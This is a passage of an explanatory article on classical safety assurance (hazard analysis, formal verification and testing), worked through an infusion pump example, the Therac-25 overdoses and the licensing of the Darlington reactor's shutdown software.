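# Hazard analysis, formal verification and testing as safety assurance for software and older machine learning, and their limits

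## The three steps of classical assurance

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that provides grounds for letting a dangerous system operate. Most of the people who need those grounds did not build the system. They include the regulator who licenses a reactor, the airline that flies a new aircraft, and the hospital that buys a radiation machine. They cannot redo the designers' work, so the designers give them evidence that an outsider can check. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reviewing this evidence should cost at most a tenth as much as assembling it.

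For about half a century, engineers have produced evidence that a system is safe in three steps. They list what could go wrong, verify the design against written requirements, and test the result in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safe when its risk, a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, is below a level that society tolerates. That level is different for passenger jets and military jets. Some fields have a very good safety record. Commercial jets, for example, had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022.

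An infusion pump, which pushes a drug through a thin tube into a patient at a set rate, is small enough to show the whole workflow. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* lists its main parts as a small computer, the pumping mechanism, sensors, an alarm, and the keys and display. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, received 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, according to the review *Ambulatory chemotherapy*. One fault described in the review is a pump that registers a rate of 10 ml per hour as 100. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2012) counts 87 recalls over the same years.

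### Listing what could go wrong

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as air in the tube of an infusion pump while the motor runs. A failure mode is one way a component or function can go wrong, such as a sensor whose reading sticks.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured meeting, a method that comes from the chemical industry. The international guide to it is the IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe the procedure. A team of people who know the design, its operation and its maintenance divides the system into elements and states what each should do. The team then combines that intention with short guide words, asks what each deviation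 could cause, and looks for a remedy. For "deliver 5 ml per hour" the result might begin like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | A possible cause | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No drug flows | The nurse pauses the pump and forgets to resume | Untreated pain |
| More | Drug flows faster than 5 ml per hour | The pump hangs far above the patient and gravity drives the flow | Overdose |
| Less | Drug flows more slowly | A kink in the tube | Underdose |
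| Reverse | Fluid flows back towards the pump | The pump sits far below the patient and siphons | Missed dose |
| As well as | Air flows along with the drug | Nobody filled the tube completely before the start | Air in the bloodstream |
| Other than | A different drug flows | The wrong syringe | Wrong treatment |
| Late | The infusion starts late | The nurse believes that it is already running | Delayed treatment |

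Most of these causes come from lists in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers. From here on, the air bubble serves as the example hazard, because it can kill and because the pump has a part dedicated to catching it.

A HAZOP starts from what the system should do. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts, takes them one by one, and traces the effect of each failure. One row for the pump:

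| Component | Failure mode | Effect in the pump | Effect on the patient | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air sensor | Reading sticks below the alarm limit | No alarm; the motor keeps running | Any bubble in the tube reaches the bloodstream | Self-test at every start |

The stuck sensor harms nobody unless there is also air in the tube. An FMEA treats failures singly, so combinations need another tool. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a harmful event to the basic events that could cause it. An AND gate marks causes that must occur together, and an OR gate marks causes of which any one is enough. In this small tree the probabilities, per infusion, are invented:

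```
Air reaches the patient                     AND
  Air enters the tube                       OR
    A  tube not completely filled           0.01
    B  loose connection                     0.002
  The pump keeps running                    OR
    C  sensor misses the bubble             0.001
    D  software does not stop the motor     0.0001
```

If the events are independent, an OR gate gives one minus the chance that neither event occurs. For air in the tube, that is 1 − (0.99 × 0.998), or about 0.012. For a pump that keeps running, it is 1 − (0.999 × 0.9999), or about 0.0011. The AND gate multiplies these two probabilities, which gives roughly 0.000013, or 13 infusions in a million.

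That number is low mainly because the tree multiplies the probabilities of the separate failures, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that in one infusion in 10,000 somebody drops the pump, and the fall both loosens the connection and cracks the sensor. This raises the risk from 13 to 113 in a million, more than eight times what the tree showed. Analysts call such an event a common cause, and the FDA asks manufacturers to look for common causes.

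The figure for event D is also doubtful because a sensor wears out at a rate that its maker can measure on a bench, whereas a programming error is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that this kind of analysis treats failures as random events with a probability, and that neither software nor people fit the assumption. Some analysts have left programming errors out, as the makers of the Therac-25 radiation machine did in their fault tree.

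In Nancy Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts look for control actions that are unsafe in context, even if nothing fails. The standard example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part met its requirements. Engineers expected the sensors on the spacecraft's legs to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included that signal in the software requirements. The software registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

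*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the method in four steps: define the losses and hazards, diagram who controls what, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that lead to them. For example, the pump's command "stop the motor" is unsafe if it is missing when there is air in the tube, or if it is given when nothing is wrong and the patient needs the drug. It is also unsafe if it comes too late, or if it ends too soon and the motor restarts with the bubble still there. The nurse is also a controller, so the analysis includes the nurse's unsafe actions, which an FMEA of the pump's parts does not cover. After ten false alarms in a night, a nurse may silence the eleventh and press "resume" while the tube holds a real bubble.

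Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They advocate the method and refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops for the comparisons, so the claim needs independent support. Their narrower point, that accidents can happen without a failed component, is hard to dispute because such accidents have occurred.

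### From a hazard to a proof

The second step turns each hazard into a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2007), in *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model*, did this for pumps that give pain relief, on which the patient can press a button for an extra dose. Their team came from the University of Pennsylvania and the FDA. The hazard "air bubble" became the requirement that the pump must stop before a bubble can travel down the tube to the patient:

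T < V / (S + dS)

Here T is the time the pump has to stop, V the volume of the tube, S the pump's top speed and d the tolerance on that speed. With a tube of 0.5 ml, a top speed of 100 ml per hour and a tolerance of 10 percent, the pump has about 16 seconds to stop. At the nurse's setting of 5 ml per hour it would have more than five minutes, but the requirement has to hold in the worst case.

Next the team wrote the requirement as a formal property, in a logic for statements about what holds at every moment. Stripped of its symbols, the main property for air reads:

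always: if air reading > limit, then air alarm on and pump speed = 0

A second property limits the time between the alarm and the stop. Both properties concern the sensor's reading rather than the air itself. If the sensor misses a bubble, the pump still satisfies both properties while the patient receives the air, so the proof does not cover event C in the fault tree.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model or program meets its specification for every input that the specification covers. Arney and colleagues used model checking, describing the pump as a set of states, such as "stopped", "started" and "alarming", with moves between them. The checking tool begins at the starting state, follows every possible move, and tests the property in each state it reaches until it finds no new ones. If the property fails in any state, the tool prints the path that led there. The number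 of states to check can grow quickly. Their user interface has four states and their pump controller five, which makes up to 20 combinations, and alarms, timers and volumes each multiply that total. The team found that even simple devices give the tools a large number of states to manage. They also checked only a reference model, which they had not yet compared with a real manufacturer's pump.

Theorem proving reasons with symbols instead of visiting each state. Take the rule against overdose and, for simplicity, count only the extra doses. Let t be the volume already given in the current period, b the size of one dose and m the permitted maximum. The pump gives a dose only if t + b ≤ m. At the start t is zero, so t ≤ m. Suppose t ≤ m when the patient presses the button. If the pump gives the dose, the new total is t + b, which the pump has just checked is no more than m. If it gives nothing,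 the total stays at t. So the total never exceeds m, however often the patient presses and whatever the three numbers are. A test would try only one set of numbers. If each is a 16-bit value, there are about 280 trillion sets, and a computer running a million tests a second would need almost nine years to try them all.

*Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025) applied this style of proof to a prototype of the T34, a portable syringe pump common in palliative care. In SPARK, a programmer states the conditions that must hold before and after each routine runs. Automatic provers then try to prove that if the first conditions hold, the routine's code makes the second hold too.

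The overdose proof applies to ordinary numbers, but in many programs a 16-bit value cannot go above 65,535, and a larger sum wraps round to start again from zero. For example, if the program counts thousandths of a millilitre and the maximum is 65,200, a patient who has had 65,000 might ask for 1,000 more. The true sum is 66,000, but the computer stores 464, which is below the maximum, so the pump gives the overdose. Static analysis looks for faults of this kind by examining the program's text without running it. One common technique calculates the range of possible values. Here t and b can each be as large as 65,535, so their sum can reach 131,070, which does not fit in 16 bits. Because the range includes every value that could occur, the analysis covers every input. It can also raise false alarms, for instance when t never gets that high in practice but the tool cannot establish this. Jean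 distinguishes such verifiers from bug finders, which look for violations but do not guarantee that none remain. The FDA's *infusion pump software safety research* group has observed that device makers are increasingly adopting static analysis tools.

These methods find faults that tests miss. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026) reports that formal analysis of the control software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe found five timing faults before launch, which the developers said testing would not have caught. But the methods may cover only part of a specification. Of the 97 safety requirements for the generic pain-relief pump, Kim and colleagues could formalise 43, and the model had enough detail to verify 20 of those. Of the other 54, they left 31 to checks on the finished pump. The remaining 23 either concerned the pump's surroundings or were too vague, like the requirement that interruptions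 at low flow "should be minimal".

### Tests, and what happens after the sale

Testing covers what the proof leaves out and checks the proof's assumptions against a physical pump. A unit test runs one routine by itself, such as the overdose rule with a total of 65,000. An integration test joins parts and checks, for example, whether a high sensor reading actually stops the motor. In a scenario test, engineers set up the complete pump with tube and fluid, inject a bubble, and time the stop at 5 ml per hour and at top speed. In fault injection, they deliberately unplug the sensor, drain the battery or corrupt the memory, and watch what the pump does. Arney and colleagues proposed generating test sequences from their verified model and measuring their coverage, for instance whether they enter every state.

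The committee of the National Research Council explained why such tests prove less for software than for steel. Physical behaviour is mostly continuous, so an engineer can infer much from a few sample points. A tube that holds at twice the working pressure will also hold at one and a half times that pressure. The overdose rule, by contrast, works for every sum up to 65,535 and fails at 65,536. Testing also has a statistical limit, because no practical number of test hours would reveal very rare failures.

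Monitoring in service is the last source of evidence. When the FDA reviewed recalls and incident reports for pumps, it found some for which the manufacturer had listed the cause as "unknown". Later analysis traced many of these to design problems that the manufacturer could have corrected during design. Hazard analysis and verification had missed these problems, and patients encountered them.

Tests serve both verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the engineers built the system according to its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system serve the real purpose. Jean gives an example from the T34. When the nurse inserts a syringe correctly, the display shows "Check Syringe" on one line and "Loaded Correctly" on the next. An inexperienced user may take the first line for an instruction. Engineers could prove that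 the display shows exactly this text, but the text would still be confusing.

### The safety case

The results of all three steps go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The FDA recommends one for infusion pumps and describes its elements as claims, arguments and evidence. For the example pump, the top claim might be that it is safe for adults on a hospital ward. Each hazard has its own claim below that, such as the claim that no dangerous amount of air reaches the patient. The argument for this claim has two parts. The first is that the sensor detects bubbles above a certain size, and the evidence is bench tests and the self-test at every start. The second is that the pump then stops in time, and the evidence is the model checker's result, the calculation of 16 seconds and the timed scenario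 tests. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) contains a partial safety case for a family of pumps, with model-checking results as evidence.

A reviewer can now challenge specific steps in the argument, such as whether the bubble size is right for a newborn or whether the tests used the narrowest tube on sale. The FDA also advises manufacturers to argue separately that the list of hazards is complete, and its reviewers compare the case with reports from pumps already in use.

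IEC 61508 is the general standard for this workflow in electronic systems. It has counterparts for particular sectors, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62425 for railway signalling, while aviation software follows DO-178C. Many of these standards require more rigour when a failure could cause more harm.

### Components that learn from examples

Machine learning complicates the second step most. In older machine learning, engineers train a model for one task, with fixed kinds of input and output, and usually don't change it once it is in use. A pump maker could replace the fixed limit on the air sensor with such a model. Engineers would record thousands of light signals from the tube, label each one "bubble" or "no bubble", and adjust a network until its answers matched the labels.

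The old requirement contained a number that a proof could refer to, but the network has no equivalent because nobody has written down what makes a signal a bubble. According to the National Academies, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". That specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every possible signal, so safety depends on the model behaving sensibly between the examples, which it may not do. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Test pictures from the same collection would have had the same snow, so the system would have passed.

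Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. If all the recordings came from clear drugs, the bubble detector may fail on a milky nutrient solution. The National Academies describe the same problem in medical imaging, where a system trained at a university hospital makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients. Engineers usually guard against this by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as clear fluids, specified tubes and a specified temperature range. The pump then needs a detector for when it leaves that domain, and if that detector is another learned model, it will make mistakes too.

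### What the workflow assumes

The workflow depends on four conditions, and the pump meets them fairly well.

Hazards can be listed, but the textbook chapter *Safety* cautions that no technique guarantees a complete list, and that the guide words and tables only organise what experienced people can think of. The FDA was able to fill eight tables with pump hazards because so many pumps had already failed, but there is no such experience with a new kind of machine.

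The three steps assume that engineers can write a specification. Kim and colleagues could not formalize more than half of the pump's safety requirements, though most of those were still clear enough for a tester to check. For a learned component, engineers may have little to define correct behavior beyond the examples it learns from.

The environment has bounds. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable until engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions about flight no longer held and the system failed catastrophically. Arney and colleagues even considered pets chewing a pump's tube. A chewed tube leaks or lets in air, and the sensors detect those effects whatever the cause, so the design needs to handle only a short list of readings instead of every possible mishap. This may not be possible in an open environment, such as city traffic for a car, where nobody can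 list all the possible situations in advance.

The last condition is that the system stays as it was when the reviewers assessed it. The FDA expects most changes to a pump to require a new submission, because the existing evidence is about the unmodified pump. The last two conditions conflict for a system in an open environment. The National Academies hold that such a system has to keep collecting unfamiliar cases and retraining on them, and each retraining produces a model that nobody has yet assessed.

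## The Therac-25 radiation machine: a hazard analysis that left out the software

In March 1983 the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) drew up a fault tree for the Therac-25, its new machine for treating cancer with radiation. AECL left programming errors out of the tree, although the machine relied on software for safety far more than earlier models had. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. No authority held an official inquiry, so the fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and had to infer most of what they wrote about AECL's software development.

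### The machine

A medical accelerator fires a beam of electrons. For a tumour near the skin, magnets spread the beam to a safe strength and the electrons go straight into the patient. For a deeper tumour, the beam strikes a target that produces X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. In the Therac-25, this equipment sat on a turntable that rotated the right set into the beam's path. The turntable also had a "field-light" position, where a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would land, and no beam was supposed to fire. The main hazard was a beam at X-ray strength with no filter in its path.

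The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented it from firing with the wrong equipment in place. AECL decided that the Therac-25's computer could do much of this work, so it left out some of the hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine.

### The fault tree of March 1983

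The analysts stated three assumptions:

- Testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and the analysis would not include any that remained.
- Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
- Computers make errors because of faulty components or random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

Software indeed does not wear out, but the other two assumptions took the programmer off the list of possible causes.

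The tree did contain the right events. One box read "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. Another read "Computer selects wrong mode", with 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL justified neither number. A small OR gate shows what such a number can hide:

```
Computer selects wrong energy        OR
  A  hardware fault or random noise  10⁻¹¹
  B  programming error               left out
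```

If the figures are chances per treatment, and AECL's eleven machines each gave 30 treatments a day on 300 days a year, then with A alone the computers would select a wrong energy about once in a million years. Suppose a programming error also causes a wrong selection in one treatment in 100,000. This guess is plausible, because Leveson (1995) notes in *Medical Devices* that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anybody. An OR gate approximately adds small probabilities, so the total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻¹¹ per treatment, or about one wrong selection a year. Nearly all of that risk comes from programming errors, the branch missing from the original tree. A reader of that tree would have seen a box with the right label and a tiny number in it, and would have had little reason to look further.

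### Six overdoses

A normal single treatment is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed dose that the clinics used. The doses below are estimates.

| Date and clinic | Dose in rads | Harm to the patient | AECL's explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | The suspected malfunction was impossible |
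| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | A faulty switch on the turntable |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired with grafts | The machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | Perhaps an electrical problem |
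| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Brain injury; died three weeks later | A software fault |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications, while already terminally ill | Another software fault |

In the first Tyler accident, the patient was in a shielded room, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed Return to move through the other fields and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The dose display showed 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again. At another clinic, a therapist reported that low-dose warnings came up about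 40 times on some days.

The reading was falsely low because the beam had overwhelmed the dose meters, and the operator had no other instrument to check it against.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Hamilton fault, but they suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position and redesigned that part. They then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. In its report to the FDA, the company admitted it could not be certain of the cause. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had not believed their first patient's burn came from an overdose.

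### Two faults in the code

Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator after the second accident there until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The trick was to edit the prescription quickly. The fault is a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two tasks running side by side gets there first. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's description, and in outline it ran like this:

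1. The operator types "x", fills in the other fields and reaches the bottom of the screen. The keyboard program marks the entry as complete and stores the chosen mode.
2. The data-entry routine reads the mode, loads the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. A delay routine, which runs several times during those eight seconds, should notice any edits. It looks for them only while a certain marker is on, and it switches that marker off at the end of its own first run. From then on it misses every edit.
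4. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds are up. A separate task reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine finishes with the magnets, finds the entry marked complete and hands over to the next stage. It never reads the mode again.

The machine now had beam settings for X-rays and a turntable set for electrons, and no part of the program compared the two. The screen showed the corrected prescription. The program also flagged the entry as complete once the cursor had reached the bottom line, even if it had since moved, so the entry stage could end while the operator was still editing. AECL repaired the edit check and added a variable to record whether the cursor had left the bottom line.

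The last Yakima accident had a different cause. While the operator prepared a treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold nothing above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero, like the 16-bit total in the infusion pump example, and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" just as this happened, with the turntable still in the field-light position, and the beam came on at full energy. AECL's programmers fixed the fault by setting Class3 to a constant nonzero value on each pass instead of adding one.

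### What 2,700 hours of use could show

AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL had done a small amount of testing on a simulator and most of the rest on the complete machine. It later told the FDA that it had no single test plan for the software.

Hours of use reveal a fault only if someone happens to create the conditions that trigger it. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to trigger one fault, and an AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him the typing had to be fast. The rollover was just as hard to catch because, if the set-up routine ran once per 0.1-second scheduler cycle, the software skipped the check for only a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds. A tester who pressed "set" at that moment might have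 noticed only a pause and a dose reading of zero, which is what the Yakima console showed.

The total of 2,700 hours is also a small sample. A machine that failed at random, on average once in 10,000 hours, would run that long without a failure about three times in four. With 95 percent confidence, 2,700 hours without a failure show only that failures occur less often than about once in 900 hours. Even this bound applies only if those hours resemble clinical use, which changed as operators learned to type faster.

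People had been triggering the editing fault for years on another machine, the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the fault killed patients in Tyler, Texas, the physicist Frank Borger traced the Chicago trips to unusual ways of editing the screen and to the same error in the code. The fault had been only a nuisance in Chicago because the Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam each time.

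### What the regulator required

The FDA had cleared the Therac-25 for sale through pre-market notification, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. In May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan.

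AECL's first plan for correcting the machine had six items. The FDA asked for software documents, a test plan and an analysis of how the changes would affect the rest of the program, and it sent back successive versions of the plan. In February 1987, after the last overdose, the FDA had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. An internal FDA memo explained that the plan would probably fix the Tyler fault, but that the agency could not express confidence in the whole system.

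The fifth and final revision of the plan, issued in July 1987, was meant to protect patients even if some software errors were never found. A circuit independent of the software would shut the beam off after a single pulse of excessive radiation. A separate sensor would report the turntable's position, and an interlock would block the beam unless the target and filter were in place for X-rays. Any fault in the dose system would force the operator to re-enter the whole prescription. Hospitals and Canadian officials had asked AECL for an independent turntable sensor after the Hamilton accident, well before the deaths in Texas.

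### The second safety analysis

The FDA had also required an independent safety analysis, and AECL issued the final report in November 1988. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar in Leveson and Turner's article, describes the analysis. In the FMEA, the analysts treated any combination of software faults as one event. If software caused a failure, they did not count on other software to contain it. In the fault trees, they assigned software events a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which AECL based on the machine's past performance. They also hired an outside consultant to inspect the code that handled four dangerous functions: scanning the beam, selecting its energy, shutting it off and calibrating the dose.

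The consultant found no path through the code that would make any of the four functions malfunction. But the code for scanning and energy selection was so complex, and the time so short, that the inspection gave little confidence in those two. AECL therefore fitted them with interlocks that did not depend on the computer. These interlocks were the most important of ten hardware changes.

Leveson and Turner object to the single failure rate, which they compare to giving every kind of car failure, from brakes to radio, the same probability. They also doubt the report's description of parts of such tangled code as "straightforward". Yet they consider the FMEA's treatment of software reasonable, and the new interlocks a conservative response in most cases.

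The arithmetic supports using independent interlocks, because their benefit does not depend on knowing the software's failure rate. Suppose the software fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and an independent interlock misses one in 1,000 of those failures. The combined rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the true software rate is 50 times higher, the combined rate is also 50 times higher, but the interlock still stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous failures.

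AECL used fault trees in both studies, on essentially the same machine. The results differed mainly because in 1988 the analysts accepted that the software could be wrong. A hazard study finds only the faults its participants are willing to consider. Engineers investigating the accidents had also been slow to suspect the software, looking for a bad switch at Hamilton and an electrical fault at Tyler before anybody examined the program.

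### Can a software fault have a probability?

Engineers still disagree about whether AECL's mistake in 1988 was choosing a poor number or choosing any number. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that nobody can assess the probability that a specific software flaw will cause a serious loss, because anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it. She adds that in every software accident she has studied over 30 years, somebody had used a probabilistic assessment to show that the accident could not happen. Her experience is a warning about how organisations use such assessments, but a sample of accidents cannot show how often the assessments were right.

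Her counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that somebody can verify and so excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. SUBSAFE also made many other changes, so its record shows that a safety programme can succeed without predicted probabilities, but it doesn't show that excluding them made the submarines safer.

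Regulators have tended to agree with her. In guidance on ready-made software in medical devices, the FDA (1999) reasoned that software failures are systematic, so traditional statistics cannot be used to estimate their probability, and that manufacturers should judge the risk by the severity of the possible harm. BSI, the British standards body, gives similar advice in its *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*. In the current version of its guidance, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), the FDA asks for more documentation where a flaw could carry a probable risk of death or serious injury, and manufacturers must judge that risk before taking any safeguards into account.

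The international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, went further in 2006 and required manufacturers to assume that a dangerous software failure has a probability of 100 percent. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, calls that rule unworkable for standalone software, because almost every risk would then be unacceptable. The 2015 amendment limits the assumption to sorting software into safety classes. Elsewhere, the consultancy argues, manufacturers can estimate at least the order of magnitude of the probability from tests, similar products and experience in use. Other probabilities, such as that of a user's mistake, are also hard to estimate, but manufacturers don't assume they are 100 percent.

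This argument has some merit. A program behaves the same way whenever it receives the same inputs at the same times, but patients and operators supply those inputs irregularly, so failures occur with some frequency in a given pattern of use. The estimate becomes unreliable when the pattern changes, as it did at Tyler when an operator learned to type quickly. The consultancy's figure is also modest. For new software developed by the rules and tested almost completely, it would assume no more than one failure in 100 uses. A clinic giving 30 treatments a day could not accept that limit for a lethal beam, so it would need an interlock whichever side of the dispute it took.

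## The Darlington reactor: proof as a condition of a licence

While hospitals were treating patients with the Therac-25, its maker, AECL, was also moving safety functions from hardware to software in a nuclear power station. Ontario Hydro, a public utility, had hired AECL to develop the emergency shutdown systems for Darlington, a four-reactor station it was building east of Toronto. Computers would decide when to shut the reactors down, a job done by relays and analogue circuits in earlier Canadian reactors. The Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), which licensed the country's reactors, had never had to judge such a system, and it demanded something close to a mathematical proof of the code before it let the station run.

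Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) give the fullest account in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. They interviewed the utility, AECL, the regulator (AECB) and the consultants on both sides. The AECB helped pay for the survey.

### Two ways to stop a reactor

Each reactor has two shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The other injects a gadolinium nitrate solution, which also absorbs neutrons, into the liquid that surrounds the fuel channels. Both are separate from the computers that run the reactor from day to day, and the safety analysis assumes that those computers will fail.

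Each shutdown system has its own sensors and three identical "trip computers", which compare the readings with limits 15 to 20 times a second. The reactor stops when two of the three signal a shutdown. The rod system and the poison system use different makes of computer and different programming languages, so that one mistake is less likely to disable both. The rod system had about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and the poison system 13,000 lines of Pascal, plus some 6,000 lines of assembler between them. Many of these lines were explanatory comments. Craigen and colleagues were given counts of executable lines alone for the rod system, which had 1,362 in FORTRAN and 1,185 in assembler.

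### Why the regulator refused finished software

In June 1982 the AECB told Ontario Hydro that it had no objection in principle to computers, provided that the system stayed as simple as past designs. Its auditors found in 1985 that the developers were not always following their own plan and had begun coding before they issued the specification. By March 1987 the software had been written and heavily tested, but the regulator's staff had found discrepancies in the documents and could not tell whether the program met its requirements. They warned that this could delay the licence.

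Kurt Asmis directed the AECB division that had to accept or reject the software. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, he explains that the AECB already had a list of possible accidents and their consequences, but did not know how software fails, how often, or whether the usual defences worked. Three computers running the same program will make the same mistake together. Programs written by separate teams are safer, but the teams tend to make mistakes in the same places.

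If both teams misread the same requirement, the error would be a common cause that could disable both shutdown systems, like the fall that damaged two parts of the infusion pump. Each system was supposed to be unavailable for less than a thousandth of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives less than a millionth of the time for both being unavailable at once, but this is valid only if the systems fail independently.

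Misreading was a danger because the requirements were in English. Parnas (2002), in *Software Inspections We Can Trust*, gives an example of the kind of sentence they contained: shut off the pumps if the water level is above 100 metres for 4 seconds. If the surface is choppy and the level swings between 95 and 115 metres, averaging 105, a programmer who takes the sentence to mean the average level will shut off the pumps. Another may take it literally, so that the level must never dip below 100 during the 4 seconds, and will leave them running. Parnas calls the literal reading a disaster waiting to happen.

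David Parnas, a software engineering researcher then at Queen's University in Ontario, was the AECB's consultant from mid-1987. He recommended rewriting the software so that outsiders could review it. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused, arguing that the code had a good history, that it copied the logic of a proven hardware system at the Bruce station, and that a rewrite would introduce new errors. In December 1987 they held a meeting to explain to Parnas his "misconceptions" about the design. Over the following year, Harlan Mills, another prominent computer scientist, confirmed Parnas's findings, and in November 1988 Ontario Hydro's own internal review concluded that the software did not meet its original design standards.

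Ontario Hydro then hired Nancy Leveson, who would later co-write the investigation of the Therac-25. She thought the code could be reviewed but recommended changes and a fault tree analysis. The analysis traced dangerous outputs, such as a missing trip signal, back through the program's statements, whereas AECL's first fault tree for the Therac-25 had not gone through the code. The engineers found no error that could lead to a hazard, but they made 42 changes to the code as a result of the analysis.

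In *Parnas Tables*, a talk about his work on the verification for Ontario Hydro, Bill Kelly recalls that the regulator judged a check by Leveson's fault tree method inadequate. He gives no reason, but the regulator's demands suggest one. The AECB wanted evidence that the code was consistent with its specification and did nothing extra. A fault tree covers only the dangerous outputs that the analysts choose to trace. It also cannot show that a program meets its specification when the specification is ambiguous.

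### Three sets of tables and a walkthrough

In January 1989 Parnas proposed a way out that left the code as it was. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure:

1. Experts on the reactor wrote a mathematically precise description of what each shutdown system had to do, in the form of tables.
2. A team of programmers took the code one routine at a time and wrote tables of what it actually did, relating each routine's outputs to its inputs.
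3. A separate team compared the two sets. Where the mathematics differed, it worked out whether the behaviour differed too.
4. The teams presented the results to the AECB in a walkthrough, with an independent consultant to the regulator in the chair.

A small example shows what the tables add. One reason for a trip is that the neutron level in the core exceeds a limit, and operators can select a different limit for abnormal conditions with two buttons, ON and OFF. In English the rule might read: "ON requests the abnormal limit and OFF cancels it." This table is from the later redesign of the rod system, and Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, reproduce it in their own notation:

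| Condition | Abnormal limit |
|---|---|
| ON not pressed, OFF not pressed | No change |
| ON not pressed, OFF pressed | Cancelled |
| ON pressed, OFF not pressed | Requested |
| ON pressed, OFF pressed | Requested |

A valid table has to pass two checks. Its conditions must be disjoint, which means that no two can be true at once, and complete, which means that at least one is always true. In symbols, for conditions c₁ to cₙ:

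```
disjoint:   (cᵢ and cⱼ) is false whenever i ≠ j
complete:   (c₁ or c₂ or ... or cₙ) is always true
```

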